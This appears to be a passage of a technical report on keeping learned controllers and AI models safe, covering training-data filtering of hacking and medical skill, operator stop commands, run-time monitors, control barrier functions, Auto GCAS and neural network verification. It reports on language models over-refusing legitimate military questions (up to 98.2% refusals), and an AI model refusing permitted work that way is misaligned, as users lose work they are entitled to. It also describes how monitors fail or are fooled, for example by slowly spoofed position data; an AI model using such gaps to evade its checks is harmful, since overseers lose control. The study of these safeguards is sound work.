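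Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more finely, removing single words and word fragments from the training data. Their models were too small to show any dangerous skills, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to keep biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had only the effect of cutting computing power to about a 30th. The filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The method also worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, but Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many weights as the largest model they tried.

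Moonshot's experience with a model of that size was less encouraging. In October 2026, it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with a great deal of further training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed this training was also making the model better at breaking into software. Because anyone would be able to download the finished model, Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of the further training but kept the general coding tasks. It measured the effect with an in-house test that gave the model up to three attempts to write a working attack on each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel.

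| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the gain from the further training (9.5 of 57.2 points). The released model is still more than twice as successful as its predecessor. The UK's AI Security Institute also found it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

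Timing may partly explain why removal worked so much better for medicine and biology. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained K3, so the cuts came after K3 had already learned about security from its original data, while the other two teams started from scratch. Security skill may also be harder to separate from skills the model is meant to keep, because breaking into software is largely a matter of programming well, and Moonshot kept the programming data. Moonshot's comparison can't show which explanation matters more. If the second one does, removing a few manuals from a military planning model's training data will not stop it from working out much of what they contained.

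### The operator's stop command

The patrol boat's operator can press a button to stop it. This is a limit too, but it comes with a time budget. Suppose the picture takes one second to reach the shore and the command takes another second to get back, for a total link delay of 2 seconds. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice the problem and decide. At full speed, the boat covers:

15 × (2 + 5) = 105 metres before it starts to slow down

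15²/2 = 112.5 metres while it brakes

That makes 217.5 metres in all. If the boat turns towards a freighter 200 metres away, it will hit the freighter even though the operator did nothing wrong.

The designers had already required the boat to start braking 312.5 metres from another vessel. If the controller fails to brake at that point, the operator can stop the boat 95 metres from the other vessel, which prevents a collision but breaks the 200-metre rule. To keep 200 metres with only the operator as a backup, the problem would have to become visible while the boat is still 417.5 metres from the other vessel.

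Slowing down shortens both the distance the boat travels during the operator's reaction time and the distance it needs to brake. At a speed of v metres per second, the boat needs 7v + v²/2 metres to stop. At 9.5 metres per second this is about 112 metres, almost exactly what it needs from full speed with no delay. Capping the speed at 9.5 metres per second can therefore make up for the operator's reaction time, but it reduces the boat's top speed by more than a third.

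Five seconds may be realistic for an operator watching one boat and expecting trouble, but an operator watching six could easily take longer. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve decisions the computer has already made adds only a veneer of oversight, and the same could be true of an operator who has not needed the button for months.

The command also needs a route to the engine that bypasses the learned controller. Otherwise the fault that makes the operator press the button might also stop the button from working.

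### When the link fails

A stop button is useless without a radio link, so designers often have the shore station send a steady stream of messages, each of which allows the boat to carry on for a short time. If the messages stop, the boat's permission to continue runs out.

With the ten-second limit the designers were considering earlier, the boat could travel 150 metres at full speed before it treated the link as lost, and another 112.5 metres if it then braked to a stop. A three-second limit cuts the total from 262.5 metres to 157.5, but then every brief fade in the signal interrupts the patrol. A compromise is to start braking after three seconds and turn for home after ten. If the link comes back after six seconds, the boat has slowed only to 12 metres per second and can resume its patrol.

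It is harder to decide what the boat should do once the link is definitely gone. The answer is easy for railway signals, as Winther and Fredriksen note, because they can all switch to "stop". But a boat that stops in the ferry lane endangers the ferry, and an aeroplane can't stop at all. If the boat returns home, an enemy can clear it from the harbour approach by jamming the link, and if it carries on, nobody can intervene. The designers might have the boat stop if it is in the anchorage, but move out of the way first if it is in the ferry lane. That works only while the boat can determine its position, and an enemy who can jam the radio may well be jamming the satellite signals too.

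The safe choice is clearer for the gun. When the permission runs out, a relay opens the firing circuit. But then the boat can't fire when an enemy is jamming it, which is when its commander may most want it to.

### Constrain the AI, or build around it?

Engineers disagree about where to place the limits. Some take what Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective and try to justify confidence in the AI itself by training, testing and restricting it, for example with filtered training data or single-purpose models. Others take the dependability perspective, assuming as little as possible about the AI and relying on simpler parts around it, such as caps and interlocks. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards dependability because, they argue, engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any critical component, and nobody can get this for a learned one.

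Winther and Fredriksen use a car to make the same argument. Its adaptive cruise control can use AI to give a smoother ride, while a separate system with radar and simple rules prevents collisions. If the AI misjudges a gap, the simple system brakes. The passengers get a jerky ride, but the manufacturer now has a reliability problem rather than a safety problem, which usually takes much less rigorous evidence to address. On the patrol boat, the equivalent would be a radar that cuts the engine when something large is too close ahead.

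That would probably work for a ferry, but a swimmer's head is a poor radar target. To protect the swimmer, the simple system would need a camera and a network to interpret the picture, and someone would then have to justify confidence in that network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this difficulty is common and that engineers will need some of both approaches. They suggest layers of guards, each simpler than the one it checks, down to one that uses no AI. Winther and Fredriksen also concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving.

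Building around the AI seems the better choice wherever a simple measurement can reveal the danger, as with speed, position or a large object ahead. It does much less to ensure that the AI performs its task correctly. If a simple device could check whether the boat had correctly identified a fishing vessel, the designers would have used that device instead of the network. Similarly, when software labels targets, an interlock can prevent a shot and a boundary can confine it to an area, but neither can establish that the truck in the picture is military.

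Both approaches can also make a system less useful. Winther and Fredriksen point out that constraints on the AI reduce its capabilities, which weakens the reason for using it. A monitor that checks every command has a similar effect, because it will reject a clever manoeuvre that its rules don't cover. Winther and Fredriksen prefer to let the AI act freely and to step in only when the vehicle itself gets close to danger, which requires a backup that can take over quickly enough.

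Military users already complain about limits that developers designed for the public. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public language models and three military ones on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions, choosing realistic ones that a model might treat as unsafe. The most restrictive model refused 98.2% of them, and the least restrictive public model answered only two thirds. All three military models came from the team's own company, EdgeRunner AI, and one of them, which the company had adapted from the public model gpt-oss-20b, still refused 96.7%. Because the veterans picked questions that were likely to be refused, these figures don't measure how often soldiers would meet refusals in ordinary use, but they do show how badly a limit can fit a new set of users. For example, a soldier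 defending a convoy may need to ask about the same tactics as someone planning to attack it.

The patrol boat has the same problem with its speed. Suppose it has two minutes to reach a vessel that it must identify up close. At 15 metres per second, it can reach anything within 1,800 metres. Capped at 9.5 metres per second, the limit that made the stop button effective, it can reach only 1,140 metres and so covers 40% of the area. The harbour would then need two or three boats to do the work of one, and each would need its own operator and be another obstacle for the ferry. The harbourmaster might reasonably decide to send a crewed launch instead.

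## Monitors that take over while the system runs

A permanent speed cap slows the patrol boat even on the many trips when nothing goes wrong. A monitor can instead let the learned controller use full speed, and hand over to a trusted backup controller only when the boat is about to run out of room. This is called run-time assurance, and the planned test of the neural network wingman also relied on it.

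### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The idea grew out of the Simplex architecture, which control engineers proposed in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade the software of a machine that was already running. A simple, trusted controller backed up a complicated one that performed better, and took over if the complicated one malfunctioned. Lui Sha called this "using simplicity to control complexity" when he wrote about the design for aerospace in 2001.

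In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the history from there to F3269, a standard for uncrewed aircraft published in 2017 by the standards organisation ASTM. They also describe a draft of the standard's second edition, which divides the system into five parts.

| Part | What it does | On the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Performs the task, without anyone having to trust it | The neural network that steers |
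| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the trusted parts use it | Compares the satellite speed with the engine's revolutions |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects a recovery | Compares the distance to the boundary with the distance needed to stop |
| Switch | Connects the selected controller to the machinery | Passes on commands from either the network or the backup |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | The backup controller, which brakes |

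The other four parts need as much assurance as the network would have needed on its own, which for a boat that could kill someone is the strictest level. They are easier to assure because they are simple, like the small command limiter. The monitor requires no proof about the network, so developers can replace the network without starting the safety work again. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) adds that this work gets no harder as the network grows. An airworthiness argument can therefore rest on the trusted parts.

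The monitor and the backup must work in every condition in which the network may operate. Suppose the boat's radar can pick out a dinghy in waves of up to 1 metre, but the operating envelope allows waves of up to 1.5 metres. In waves above 1 metre, nothing would trigger the backup. Under the draft standard, the designers must either add a monitor that works in those waves or forbid the boat to operate in them.

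The recovery can be crude. In a cargo-drone study by the German Aerospace Center, the monitor ends the flight if the drone crosses a virtual fence, so that it comes down before it reaches a populated area. In another example, a light aircraft with a learning autopilot has an automatic backup, with the human pilot as a second backup.

The quality of the network still matters. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues presents run-time assurance as an addition to confidence in the main controller, and simple arithmetic supports this. If the monitor fails on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when the boat needs it, and the network heads for the boundary once in 100 hours, the boat will cross the boundary about once in 100,000 hours. With a worse network that heads for the boundary ten times an hour, the boat will cross it about once in 100 hours.

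The Collins taxiing demonstration, whose network was trained only on morning images, used an architecture based on the 2017 standard. A monitor can protect the aircraft from such a network by detecting drift from the centre line, provided that it gets the aircraft's position from another source. It doesn't need to recognise afternoon light. Taxiing is a forgiving test, though, because an aircraft on the ground can usually just brake.

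### The switching rule on the boat

The boat's monitor compares two distances. Suppose the designers have fitted stronger reverse thrust since the earlier calculations, so that the boat now brakes by a = 1.5 metres per second every second instead of 1. Reading the sensors and reversing the engine takes τ = 1 second. From a speed of v, the boat needs this much room:

stopping distance = vτ + v²/2a

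At 15 metres per second: 15 × 1 + 15²/(2 × 1.5) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres

If d is the distance to the boundary straight ahead, the monitor switches to the backup when:

d ≤ vτ + v²/2a

At 5 metres per second, the switching distance is only about 13 metres, so a slow boat can work close to the line.

Like the boat heading for the anchored freighter, a boat doing 15 metres per second at 80 metres from the line obeys every limit but can't stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the limits now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep the system within those limits indefinitely. The monitor has to act before the boat leaves the safe set.

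The size of the safe set depends on the backup. If the backup turns the boat by 15 degrees a second instead of braking, the boat follows a circle with a radius of about 57 metres and needs about 72 metres of room, including the delay. The network could then stay in control for another 18 metres, but the boat would come out of the turn at full speed, perhaps towards a ferry.

The calculation also depends on accurate numbers. If the boat's true speed is 10% above the measured 15 metres per second, it is travelling at 16.5. It then needs 16.5 + 16.5²/3 = 107.25 metres to stop, so it overshoots the line by about 17 metres. Weed around the propeller can cause a similar overshoot. If it cuts the braking to 1.2 metres per second squared, the boat overshoots by nearly 19 metres even with a perfect speed reading.

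Designers can allow for errors of known size. To cover a 10% speed error and a 10-metre position error, the monitor has to switch at about 117 metres, which reduces the water the network can operate in by another 27 metres.

They also have to decide when the network gets control back. If the engine reverses in half a second instead of the full second the formula allows, the boat has 7.5 metres to spare when it starts braking. Once it slows to below 7.5 metres per second, about 26 metres from the line, the formula no longer requires braking. The monitor returns control, the network opens the throttle again, and the monitor has to take over a moment later. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering. One remedy is to return control only when the boat has, say, 30 metres more than the switching distance, or has turned away from the line.

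### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

A safety filter acts earlier and more gently than a switch. It changes the network's command by as little as it can. For the boat, the filter tracks the room that would be left over if the boat braked at once, ignoring the one-second delay to keep the formula short:

h = d − v²/2a

As long as h is positive, the boat can stop inside the boundary. The filter allows h to shrink, but no faster than a set fraction α of its current value each second:

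dh/dt ≥ −αh

The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may fall, so it can approach zero without reaching it. To turn this into a limit on the throttle, let u be the boat's acceleration. When the boat heads straight for the line, d falls at a rate of v and v changes at a rate of u, which gives:

dh/dt = −v − vu/a

The filter's condition then becomes:

−v − vu/a ≥ −αh

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With α = 0.2 per second and a speed of 15 metres per second, the limits are as follows.

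| Distance to the boundary | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 125 m | +1.0 m/s² |
| 150 m | 75 m | 0 |
| 100 m | 25 m | −1.0 m/s² |
| 75 m | 0 | −1.5 m/s² |

If the network commands an acceleration of 0.5 at 200 metres, the filter passes the command on unchanged. If the network commands a constant speed at 100 metres, the filter makes the boat brake at 1.0 instead. The switch would have done nothing at that distance, then braked at the full 1.5 from 90 metres.

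To slow down this smoothly, a boat at full speed has to start braking 150 metres from the line. Raising α to 1 per second lets it hold full speed until 90 metres, but it then has to brake much more suddenly. Whatever the value of α, this filter never requires more than the boat's maximum braking while h is positive, because the designers built the braking distance into h.

A real boat also has a rudder, so the filter has to choose a combination of commands. In general form, it solves this problem many times a second:

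minimise ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_des is the list of commands that the network outputs, and u is the list that the boat carries out. The expression between the double bars measures how far apart they are. Designers give each command a weight, since a degree of rudder and a metre per second of speed aren't directly comparable. The function h is a control barrier function if there is always a command that meets the condition.

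### A boundary and other aircraft at once

Fixed-wing aircraft are harder to protect than boats because they can't stop and have to roll before they can turn. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that keeps an aircraft away from other aircraft and inside a boundary at the same time. The filter can adjust the commands for forward acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate.

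None of those commands moves the aircraft sideways immediately. Rolling changes the bank angle, which changes the heading, which then bends the aircraft's path away from the danger. If h measures only distance, its rate of change doesn't depend on the commands, so the filter has nothing to adjust. The team compared three ways of building a function whose rate of change does depend on them, and found that a careless choice can leave some of the commands unused. For example, the filter might slow the aircraft without rolling it away.

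To handle several dangers together, the team merged their separate functions into one. With two of them, the formula is:

h = −(1/κ) · ln( e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) )

This formula is a smooth version of taking the smaller number. If the patrol boat has 25 metres to spare from the boundary and 100 metres from a ferry, the formula with κ = 0.1 per metre gives almost exactly 25. If the boat has 25 metres to spare from both, the formula gives about 18. The result is never larger than the true minimum, so the error is on the cautious side, and a larger κ reduces the error.

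The filter avoided both dangers in simulations, first on a simple model of an aircraft's motion and then on a much more detailed one. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the aircraft can carry out whatever the filter commands. Molnar and colleagues point out that simply capping the commands voids the guarantee, as does relaxing the safety condition to fit the caps. They tuned the filter so that its commands stayed reasonable in the simulations. For an aircraft with real limits on how hard it can roll or accelerate, the evidence that the filter works therefore comes only from the simulations.

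### Auto GCAS

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots over Arizona. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times. At around the third call, the jet automatically rolled its wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

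Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with this story. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) that saved the student is a form of run-time assurance that monitors a human pilot instead of a neural network.

No simple formula describes the safe set over mountains, so Auto GCAS uses the jet's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. It must begin a recovery when the predicted recovery path would only just clear the ground. The manoeuvre is a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and the pilot can override it. Aviation Today (2018) reported that the system acts only after the point at which an alert pilot would have reacted, and returns control after the recovery.

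Waiting that long matters because fighter pilots deliberately fly fast and low. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive false warnings as the main limitation of the ground collision systems of the time. Pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings. A needless pull-up is worse than a needless warning because it can spoil an attack or surprise the pilot of a jet flying alongside.

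The patrol boat's operator could lose patience in the same way. If the network steers the boat towards the boundary twice a year and the monitor brakes needlessly once a week, 52 of the year's 54 interventions are false alarms. An operator trying to avoid a ferry might well switch the monitor off.

Development of Auto GCAS began in 1983 or earlier and met fierce resistance from pilots, according to ASASI's presentation *Distrust of Automation* (2021). The developers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore stays off if it can't verify the data about which way up the aircraft is, according to FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*.

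Air Force researchers finished a series of 103 test flights in 2010, with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. That is about 16 per flight, so the crews must have triggered most of them deliberately. The tests are strong evidence that the manoeuvre works, but weaker evidence about false activations in ordinary flying. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014. Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees, reported that the first save came within weeks and changed many pilots' minds.

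The latest public count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. It comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, quoted on 2 December in NEWSru.co.il's report on Israel's purchase of the system, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers too, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

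Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement, though much less when a student pilot is unconscious in a dive. The US Air Force credits a different version of the system with saving three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin counts only one of the three, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning, and the pilot pulled up without further help. The Air Force counted it because the pilot was disoriented and would probably have kept descending without the warning.

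A version that also prevents mid-air collisions has been slower to arrive. The system can locate the ground from its map, but it needs other aircraft to report their positions. The combined version succeeded in flight tests in 2017. Some years later, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that it still couldn't enter service because the jets lacked a data link that was fast enough and encrypted.

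### Crews working with a monitor

Pilots came to trust Auto GCAS partly because it rarely acts. Crews have more difficulty with a safety filter that adjusts commands throughout a mission. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) describes a Georgia Tech simulator study in which 27 people, 22 of them with no flying experience, worked aboard an imaginary surveillance aircraft with an AI pilot. They had to classify every ship in an area quickly while staying out of range of armed enemy ships.

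Each participant flew eight missions, one for each combination of four kinds of AI behaviour with either 10 or 20 ships. In one kind, the AI used control barrier functions to bend the participant's chosen route around each danger zone. The aircraft suffered less damage, but the missions took longer. This is roughly what one would expect from the boat calculation, since a filter needs extra room and time to improve safety.

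Participants rated this behaviour more highly than the others, but they became frustrated when the AI changed their routes without explaining why. They understood the situation better when the AI had to ask for their approval. A monitor with one second to act can't ask first, but it could show the operator which limit it enforced and how close the boat came. The study is only modest evidence about military crews, who would have far more training and might learn to anticipate the filter.

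### How monitors fail

A monitor that shares a satellite receiver with the network does not protect against false signals, because both will use the same wrong position.

The input manager in F3269 is meant to catch such errors. It can reject a position that jumps 60 metres in a second, because the boat can't travel that fast. An enemy who shifts the apparent position by only 1 metre per second might escape notice, and after five minutes the boat would be 300 metres from where its instruments show it. A radar measurement of the distance to the pier would reveal the drift if the monitor checked the position against it.

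Once a monitor can detect bad data, its designers still have to decide what it should do next. Auto GCAS can stay off because a pilot is normally flying the jet. If the boat's monitor stays off, the network keeps running with nothing enforcing the boundary, but if the monitor brakes, the boat may stop in front of a ferry.

Sometimes no safe recovery is left. The boat can stop from full speed in 90 metres, which is enough margin for a fixed boundary on a chart. But stopping takes 11 seconds, and a ferry approaching head-on at 10 metres per second covers 110 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to act at 200 metres just for the boat to stop as the ferry reaches it. The boat needs to turn away instead, and between the ferry and a pier there may be no room. A monitor that predicts further ahead can act while the boat still has room to escape, but it will also react to more ferries that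 were going to turn anyway.

Monitors can also set conflicting limits. At 100 metres from the boundary, the filter requires the boat to brake at 1.0 or more. If a ferry is closing from behind, a collision monitor might require it to accelerate by at least 0.5. No throttle setting satisfies both, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. The merging formula doesn't help because it needs compatible limits, and Molnar and colleagues describe the general conditions for compatibility as an open problem.

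The draft of F3269 requires designers to set clear priorities between monitors but leaves them to decide which monitor comes first. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on how to decide this. For the patrol boat, crossing a line on the chart is usually better than a collision, but it may not be if the line marks the edge of a minefield.

The most serious gap for military use, which interlocks and boundaries also leave, is that nobody knows how to write a function h that stays positive only while the vehicle in the picture is a legitimate target. A designer could have a second network check the first, but two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to make similar mistakes. Suppose each wrongly labels 5% of civilian trucks as military. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 0.25% of the trucks, but if they share half of their errors, both will be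 wrong about at least 2.5%.

The same difficulty affects the boat's ordinary work. Its backup can brake but can't watch a harbour, so every intervention interrupts the patrol. Distance and speed monitors also don't detect when the boat is loitering in an empty corner. Another monitor could raise an alarm when no reports arrive for an hour, but this could cause false alarms at four in the morning, when there may be no ships to report.

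## Proving how a learned controller behaves across a range of inputs

Run-time monitors let designers use a network they don't trust. Designers can sometimes also prove, before deployment, that the network never gives a certain kind of bad command for any input in a stated set. This is called formal verification. Testing can't give the same guarantee, because each test covers only one input and even two or three sensors can produce more combinations of readings than anyone could try.

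For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the question is:

Is f(x) in Y for every x in X?

On the patrol boat, X might contain every combination of speed and distance in which a vessel is less than 250 metres ahead, and Y every throttle command that slows the boat. A verification tool may prove the property, run out of time, or find a counterexample, which is an input in X that produces an output outside Y. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a proof is much harder.

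### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose the boat has two range sensors, each scaled so that its reading lies between 0 and 1, and a tiny network works out how far they disagree:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the readings are 0.9 and 0.4, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0, so y is 0.5. The designers want a proof that y never exceeds 1.5.

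Interval arithmetic handles every pair of readings at once by following the smallest and largest possible values through each step:

x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so its ReLU lies in [0, 1]

x₂ − x₁ lies in [−1, 1], so its ReLU lies in [0, 1]

y lies in [0, 2]

The upper limit of 2 is valid but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5. To reach 2, both terms would have to equal 1, so each reading would have to be larger than the other. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two terms as unrelated. Splitting the problem according to which reading is larger fixes it:

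If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first term lies in [0, 1] and the second is 0, so y ≤ 1

If x₂ ≥ x₁, the first term is 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so y ≤ 1

One of these cases always applies, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

Carrying limits through a network layer by layer is called bound propagation. Branch-and-bound means splitting the problem whenever the limits are too loose, then bounding each piece separately. The tool carries on until it has proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. It can split on whether a ReLU's input is positive, as here, or cut up the ranges of the inputs. (Halving the range of both readings gives four squares, and interval arithmetic proves y ≤ 1 on each of them.)

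Better bounds reduce the amount of splitting. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, which is the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. Applying this to both terms gives:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The readings cancel, so this proof needs no splitting. They rarely cancel completely in larger networks, and tools that use linear bounds like these still have to split.

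Splitting can produce too many cases to check. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of positive and negative ReLU inputs, and the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Dividing the input ranges has the same drawback. Halving the ranges of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of every pixel in a 100 by 100 image gives 2^10,000 boxes.

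### ACAS Xu and the first useful proofs

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers had a table of more than 2 gigabytes that turned sensor measurements into advice, and they worried about fitting it into certified aircraft electronics. They trained 45 small neural networks as a possible replacement, which together took up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The system chooses among 45 networks based on its previous advice and how soon the aircraft will lose vertical separation.

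Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can misbehave on inputs between the simulated ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that could check those inputs too. Each network had 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. The solver avoided most of them by temporarily letting the inputs and outputs of some ReLUs disagree. It repaired these mismatches as it searched, and split a ReLU into separate active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Often, once it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds on their values determined which of the rest were active.

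The team first tried eight simple questions on Reluplex and on five existing solvers. The best of the existing ones answered three within four hours. Reluplex answered all eight, and none took longer than 93 seconds. The team then checked ten more realistic properties, including these:

| Situation | Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | The "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed limit | Proved on 41 of 45 networks; time ran out on 4 |
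| Similar conditions | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved on 1 network; failed on 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | The advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved on all 42 networks checked |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | The advice is "strong right" | Proved on the one network checked |
| Large vertical separation | The advice is never a strong turn | Time ran out |
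| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | The advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed on the one network checked |

The failure after "weak left" was a real fault. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, so this case is good evidence that the solver works but not that it finds faults simulation misses. Unlike simulation, Reluplex's proofs ruled out a bad answer anywhere in the stated range, but proving the property in the table's first row took about four and a half days of computing for the 41 networks.

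### What the tools can prove now

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each of its questions. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

Verification tools now answer the ACAS Xu questions routinely. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported that three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, took about two seconds on many of them.

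The same tool also won the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks used in both years. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
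| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing from generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers (a newer design of image network) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 95.6% | 80% |
| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 100% | 100% |

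A question also counts as solved if the tool finds a counterexample, so a high share of solved questions doesn't mean that the networks are safe. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of the 45 traffic-sign questions by showing that the property fails, and no tool proved that the property holds for any of the 45.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers are much smaller than VGGNet-16, but their operations are more complicated than ReLUs, and some of the VGGNet-16 problems are easier because only one pixel can change. Most of the image problems involve checking whether small changes to a picture could alter its label. Ruling this out matters most when someone may be deliberately attacking the system.

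α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) in the 2026 competition's main track. That includes all 1,080 questions about small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and without them the share is 91%. Some benchmarks, however, exclude easy questions. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark of photographs in 100 classes and removed images on which a simple method could already prove the property, so the 80% solved there would probably be higher on an ordinary selection.

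A reported proof can be wrong. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof counts as correct, so a mistaken one can earn full marks. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be right, but it also gave seven wrong answers on a benchmark of 72 questions about distorted images. Mistakes on the transformer benchmark are hard to catch because its designers had removed most questions with known counterexamples.

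Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. It would then matter less who wrote the tool. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It solved 3,108 questions and had no recorded wrong answers. A navy might still reasonably want a small, independent checker before relying on Vibecheck.

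### Where the vehicle can go over many steps

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice. Katz and colleagues did not establish whether an aircraft that followed the advice would avoid a collision. To find out, an analyst has to include the aircraft's motion and analyse many cycles of the control loop.

Closed-loop reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. It computes every command the network could give in those states, then every state the vehicle could reach one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region, the vehicle is safe for the number of steps computed.

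The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the tool encloses each one in a simpler shape, such as a box. The box is an over-approximation, because it includes some states that the vehicle can't reach. A safety proof based on it is still valid, but the next step starts from a set that is already too big.

The boat's original steering rule shows how badly this can go. With K = 0.5, the controller removes half the heading error each second:

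e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.5·e(t)

Suppose the boat starts up to 10 degrees off course on either side. A tool using plain intervals calculates that the correction lies between −5 and 5 degrees, then subtracts this range from the original one and gets −15 to 15 degrees. That range includes the case where a boat 10 degrees off course steers another 5 degrees the wrong way, which this controller never does.

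| Time | Actual range of error | Range from plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ±10° | ±10° |
| 1 second | ±5° | ±15° |
| 2 seconds | ±2.5° | ±22.5° |
| 5 seconds | ±0.3° | ±76° |
| 8 seconds | ±0.04° | ±256° |

After eight seconds, the calculated range includes every possible heading, so it proves nothing, even though the boat is almost perfectly on course. The first few ranges also match the actual swings of the badly tuned boat with K = 2.5, so the results for this good controller look just like those for a bad one going out of control.

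Better tools track how the command depends on the error. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, both do closed-loop analysis using more flexible shapes than boxes. For a neural network, the tracked relationship between error and command is usually approximate. Suppose a tool proves that the network's correction is always within 0.5 degrees of half the error. The error range each second is then half the previous one plus 0.5 degrees, so it shrinks from ±10 to ±5.5 to ±3.25, settling towards ±1.

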